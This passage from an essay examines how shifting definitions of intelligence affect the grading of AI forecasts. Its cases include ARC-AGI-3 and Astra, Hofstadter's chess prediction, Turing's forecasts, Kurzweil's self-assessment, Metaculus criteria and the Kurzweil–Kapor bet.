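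### Three tests, and one case

Three questions help to tell a correction from an evasion. Did anyone make the objection before the machine succeeded? Is it about something the machine still fails at? Do the critics hold humans to the same standard? An objection made only after the success may still be right, because sometimes only a machine's success shows that a proxy was poor, but then it needs to do well on the other two questions.

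ARC Prize's response to Astra is a good case to try them on. The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, explaining that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

The timing is in ARC Prize's favor. The foundation says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". *ARC-AGI-3*, published months before Astra, describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". That description alone would allow the target to be moved forever, but the paper also names a specific missing ability, adapting efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation". Two weeks before o3's success on the foundation's first test, ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize had likewise published the test's flaws and its plan for a replacement.

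The foundation has also admitted being wrong, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to protect human uniqueness. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, but ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his AGI forecast, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

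It is harder to say what Astra still fails at. The games are simpler than the real world, but that is a limitation of the test, not a failure by the model. Models still lose points under the standard software, where Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in December, 81.2%. However, Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that software and 100% when it could carry its reasoning forward, so much of the shortfall comes from the setup. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Until models have taken that test, any claim that they fail it is only a prediction.

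The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the case. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Those could be different people for each game, whereas Astra had to play every game itself. Requiring invention is a bigger problem, because most people never have a paradigm-shifting idea, and nobody denies that they have general intelligence. ARC-AGI-4 will be a fair test of what machines still lack if ordinary people can pass it, but not if only exceptional inventors can.

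## How does redefinition complicate judging whether a forecast came true?

People may change their idea of intelligence between making a forecast and judging it. They can then conclude that the forecast was wrong even though machines did exactly what the forecaster expected.

Suppose a forecaster says that within 20 years machines will do "most tasks that need intelligence". She has ten tasks in mind, and 20 years later machines can do eight of them. A grader who uses her list judges her right. A second grader, who thinks that nothing a machine can do needs intelligence, strikes off those eight tasks and judges her wrong, because machines can do neither of the remaining two. A third grader, probably the most realistic, replaces the eight with eight harder tasks. Machines can do three of these, so she scores three out of ten and is again judged wrong.

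| Grader | Tasks on the list | Tasks machines can do | Was "most" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original list | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Strikes off what machines can do | 2 | 0 | No |
| Replaces those tasks with harder ones | 10 | 3 | No |

The second grader is using Tesler's wording as a definition, so the score would be zero whatever machines could do.

The third person grading the forecast may have a good reason, since some of the original tasks may have been poor proxies for intelligence. But that is a criticism of the forecaster's choice of tasks, and she still got eight of the ten right.

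The forecaster can also shift the definition in her own favor. If she published only the phrase "most tasks that need intelligence" and not the list of tasks she had in mind, she may remember an easier list twenty years later and judge her forecast fully correct.

### Hofstadter's chess forecast

Hofstadter made a forecast of this kind in the book where he named Tesler's Theorem. On page 678, in a passage Davis quotes, he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". He allowed that some programs might beat anyone at chess, but said they would be "programs of general intelligence". They would have moods, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter thought that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside the task at hand, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess. He presented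 this as a personal opinion that might change.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times, in a story The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play well without thinking deeply, just as something can fly without flapping its wings. In 1979 Hofstadter had ranked chess with composing music and writing literature as a creative activity. He now ranked it lower, and said he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature of artistic quality.

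Deep Blue won its May 1997 rematch with Kasparov 3.5–2.5. Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, recounts that Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. A draw there would have made the match 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same. A strict grader in 1997 could have objected that one narrow match win over the champion didn't prove Deep Blue could beat every human player. That objection no longer applies to today's chess programs, which are far stronger than any human, though they still play only chess.

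Hofstadter's forecast was therefore wrong. He had claimed that any program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence, and these programs don't have it. When he later said that chess doesn't require thought, he gave up the claim he had made in 1979, so his change of mind doesn't make the forecast right.

Anyone can check who won a chess match, but people disagreed at once about what the Deep Blue result showed about intelligence. In the same story, Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, said he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking". The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, was already asking what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without being audited.

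Simon had also predicted, in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match forty years later, but the title wasn't at stake, so a very literal grader could say that Simon's forecast still hasn't come true. In the late 1980s the inventor Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998. Both forecasts name an event, so people can grade them without agreeing on whether chess takes intelligence.

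Davis was kinder to Hofstadter. After the 1996 match, he called the forecast "thoroughly disproved" but thought that "in a deeper sense" the match proved Hofstadter right, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame that advantage. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year. The match was a poor test of the deeper claim if Kasparov's victory counts for it but his defeat can't count against it.

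### Turing's forecast about words

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing made two forecasts for roughly the end of the century. One was that computers would imitate people so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of conversation. The other, which Gonçalves quotes, was that language and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

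A change in the meaning of words usually makes a forecast harder to grade, but Turing's second forecast was about such a change. He expected people to widen the word "thinking" to include machines. If they instead narrow it after each success, machines could do everything Turing hoped for and the forecast would still fail. Tesler's wording, taken as a definition, would prevent a similar forecast about "intelligence" from ever coming true.

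Turing's second forecast probably hadn't come true by 2000. When Simon said in 1996 that Deep Blue was thinking, Searle contradicted him in the same newspaper story. People still make the same objection about language models. But people also casually say that a chess program is "thinking" while it picks a move, and hardly anyone corrects them. Turing was writing about general educated opinion, so the objections of a few philosophers don't settle the matter. A good survey of the public might, if it distinguished the casual sense of "thinking" from the serious one.

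Turing's first forecast is easier to grade. Gonçalves says that machines can now pass the Turing test, and that Turing's fifty-year project took more than seventy years. That makes the forecast about two decades late, regardless of what people think the test measures.

### Kurzweil grades himself

Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 115 of his 147 predictions entirely correct and three wrong. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years.

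For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sought outside opinions on the predictions. He split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, also rated them.

| Grader | True or mostly true | In between | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
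| Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. Kurzweil's middle column holds predictions he called partially correct, while the volunteers' holds those they couldn't decide on. The graders also counted predictions differently. At the start of 2010, Kurzweil had counted 108 in the same book. Counting a successful paragraph as five predictions and a failed one as a single prediction can raise the percentage correct without changing any verdict.

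Still, these differences hardly explain a gap this large. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% was much better than chance, though it is hard to say what chance would be, because some of the predictions were bold, others were fairly obvious, and nobody had asked a comparison group to make predictions in 1999. When volunteers later graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they rated about half of them plainly false.

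The AI effect doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Assessing Kurzweil* doesn't mention it, though Kurzweil does when he discusses his prediction of growing confidence that a computer would pass the Turing test "within another one or two decades". He quotes Brooks's complaint that people stop being impressed by a program once they understand it, but he doesn't need it to defend the prediction. His main evidence is a 2006 poll of people at an AI conference, whose most popular answers were 25 years and 50 years. He marks the prediction correct, which is generous because both answers are longer than two decades.

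Many of the disputed predictions concern gadgets, so the argument is about what ordinary words mean. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct by counting the phone, camera and headset in someone's pockets and the computer and printer on the desk, and by noting that many devices contain more than one processor.

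In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the science journalist John Rennie complained that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". One of his examples is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If this only meant that smartphones and similar devices would do much of computers' work, the forecast was already true when he made it, because some of his audience probably had such devices in their pockets. A reading is too generous if it makes a forecast true on the day it was made.

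### How the AI effect can excuse a miss

Kurzweil had already used the AI effect to defend the field's record in a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits. He said it was unfair to claim that AI had failed to deliver, because people stop counting any area as AI once researchers have mastered it. His example was machine vision, by then a $300 million business. This was a reasonable reply, since anyone who doubted him could check that machine vision existed.

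In the same interview, Kurzweil predicted that by the end of the decade most software would be intelligent, "but it won't necessarily be called AI". This prediction is much harder to grade. If someone had objected in 2000 that nobody called their word processor AI, Kurzweil could have answered that his prediction had allowed for this.

Used this way, the AI effect can excuse any failed forecast. A forecaster says machines will be intelligent by a certain date, a critic says they aren't, and the forecaster accuses the critic of redefining intelligence. The forecaster can make that accusation just as easily if machines have done none of the ten tasks as if they have done eight.

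In the example at the start of this section, the AI effect is a good reason to reject the second grader's zero and restore the eight points, but it gives no reason to award the other two. Anyone who appeals to the effect should be able to name a task that the forecaster originally meant and that a machine now does.

### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

The obvious remedy is to write down the resolution criteria, the conditions for judging a forecast, before anyone knows the outcome. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have done this for AI. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can do four things:

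- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take some common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

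The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress in the game, so four separate programs packaged together wouldn't count. The question was still open on 30 October 2025. By then about 1,700 people had made forecasts, and their combined estimate was 17 October 2027.

The AI effect has little influence on criteria like these. A score of 90% is still 90% even if everyone has decided that the test is trivial. But someone still has to resolve the forecast, meaning decide whether it came true, and the first criterion leaves that person a lot to decide. The annual Loebner contest has ended, so no one can win its silver prize. Metaculus had to define a test "of the type", and settled on an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the first criterion is the hardest of the four because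 it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to expose the machine.

The SAT criterion's limit on training data has also become outdated. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams, presumably so that a system can't pass by memorizing. Developers now train models on so much of the internet that a leading model's training data almost certainly includes more than ten. A model that helps prove famous theorems could therefore fail to qualify because its training data included too many SAT exams.

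### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's best-known forecast has unusually careful rules. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges hold typed conversations with one computer and three people, spending two hours with each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer has to pass in two ways:

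1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A test session consists of at least three such trials, though the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of three settles the details, with one member representing each side and one neutral member.

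The rules also define a "Human" as a biological person as people understood the term in 2001, without genetic enhancement or help from machine intelligence. This prevents the standard from rising as people improve themselves with technology. Read literally, however, the definition might exclude anyone whose intelligence has benefited from using a computer, which could make it hard to find a judge by 2029.

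Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules of their bet if the rules turn out not to serve Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The AI effect could therefore still play a small part, since the loser could argue that a machine's success proves the test was too easy. But any change needs the agreement of both men, or of the committee if either is unavailable, so Kapor can't redefine the test alone.

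No computer is known to have passed the test under the rules of Kurzweil's bet. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but that was a different test and doesn't win the bet. The estimated chance that Kurzweil would win was 85% in October 2025 on Barnett's (2020) forecasting page, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

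In 2010 Kurzweil imagined a computer failing the Turing test in 2029 and passing it in 2033. He conceded that Kapor would win the money, but said his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor's side expected the achievement to take centuries if it happened at all. He has a point, since being wrong by four years is much better than being wrong by a century. A grader can give him credit for that by recording how far off he was, without marking the forecast correct.

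### Passing the test and missing the point

A machine can also meet written criteria without having the ability they were supposed to detect. This nearly happened in 2008, when a chatbot called Elbot convinced three of the twelve judges in the Loebner contest that it was human. One more judge would have put it over the contest's 30% threshold, which Kurzweil traces to Turing's 1950 paper, but nobody would have concluded that a chatbot of that era had human-level intelligence.

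In 2014, the organizers of a version of the Turing test said that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a conversation with it to show why, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He deserves credit for this, because accepting the result would have suited him well.

The success of language models has now put the Turing test in question. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark. That change may be justified, but forecasts about the Turing test should still be judged by that test.

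Some forecasters expect the same trouble with Metaculus's stricter question about general AI. Traders in a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that the system that meets the criteria won't really be AGI at 76%. The market's creator worried that a rigid model that can't develop truly new capabilities for itself might qualify. But the market resolves according to whether the creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI. The creator's idea of AGI may have changed by then, so this check on a fixed criterion is itself open to redefinition.

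### Two dates for AGI

Forecasts can also appear to disagree because they are about different events. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, have both given dates for AGI. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

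Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that he expected one within two to three years. He has proposed a severe test in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Any system that meets Hassabis's definition should also meet Legg's, but the reverse isn't true. For any date *t*, then:

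*P*(Minimal AGI by *t*) ≥ *P*(Hassabis's AGI by *t*)

Legg's earlier date therefore doesn't make him more optimistic than Hassabis, and one person could consistently hold both views. Suppose that in 2027 a company releases a system that can do an ordinary office worker's thinking but cannot work out relativity. The event Legg forecast would have happened, but not the one Hassabis forecast, although newspapers would probably call both AGI.
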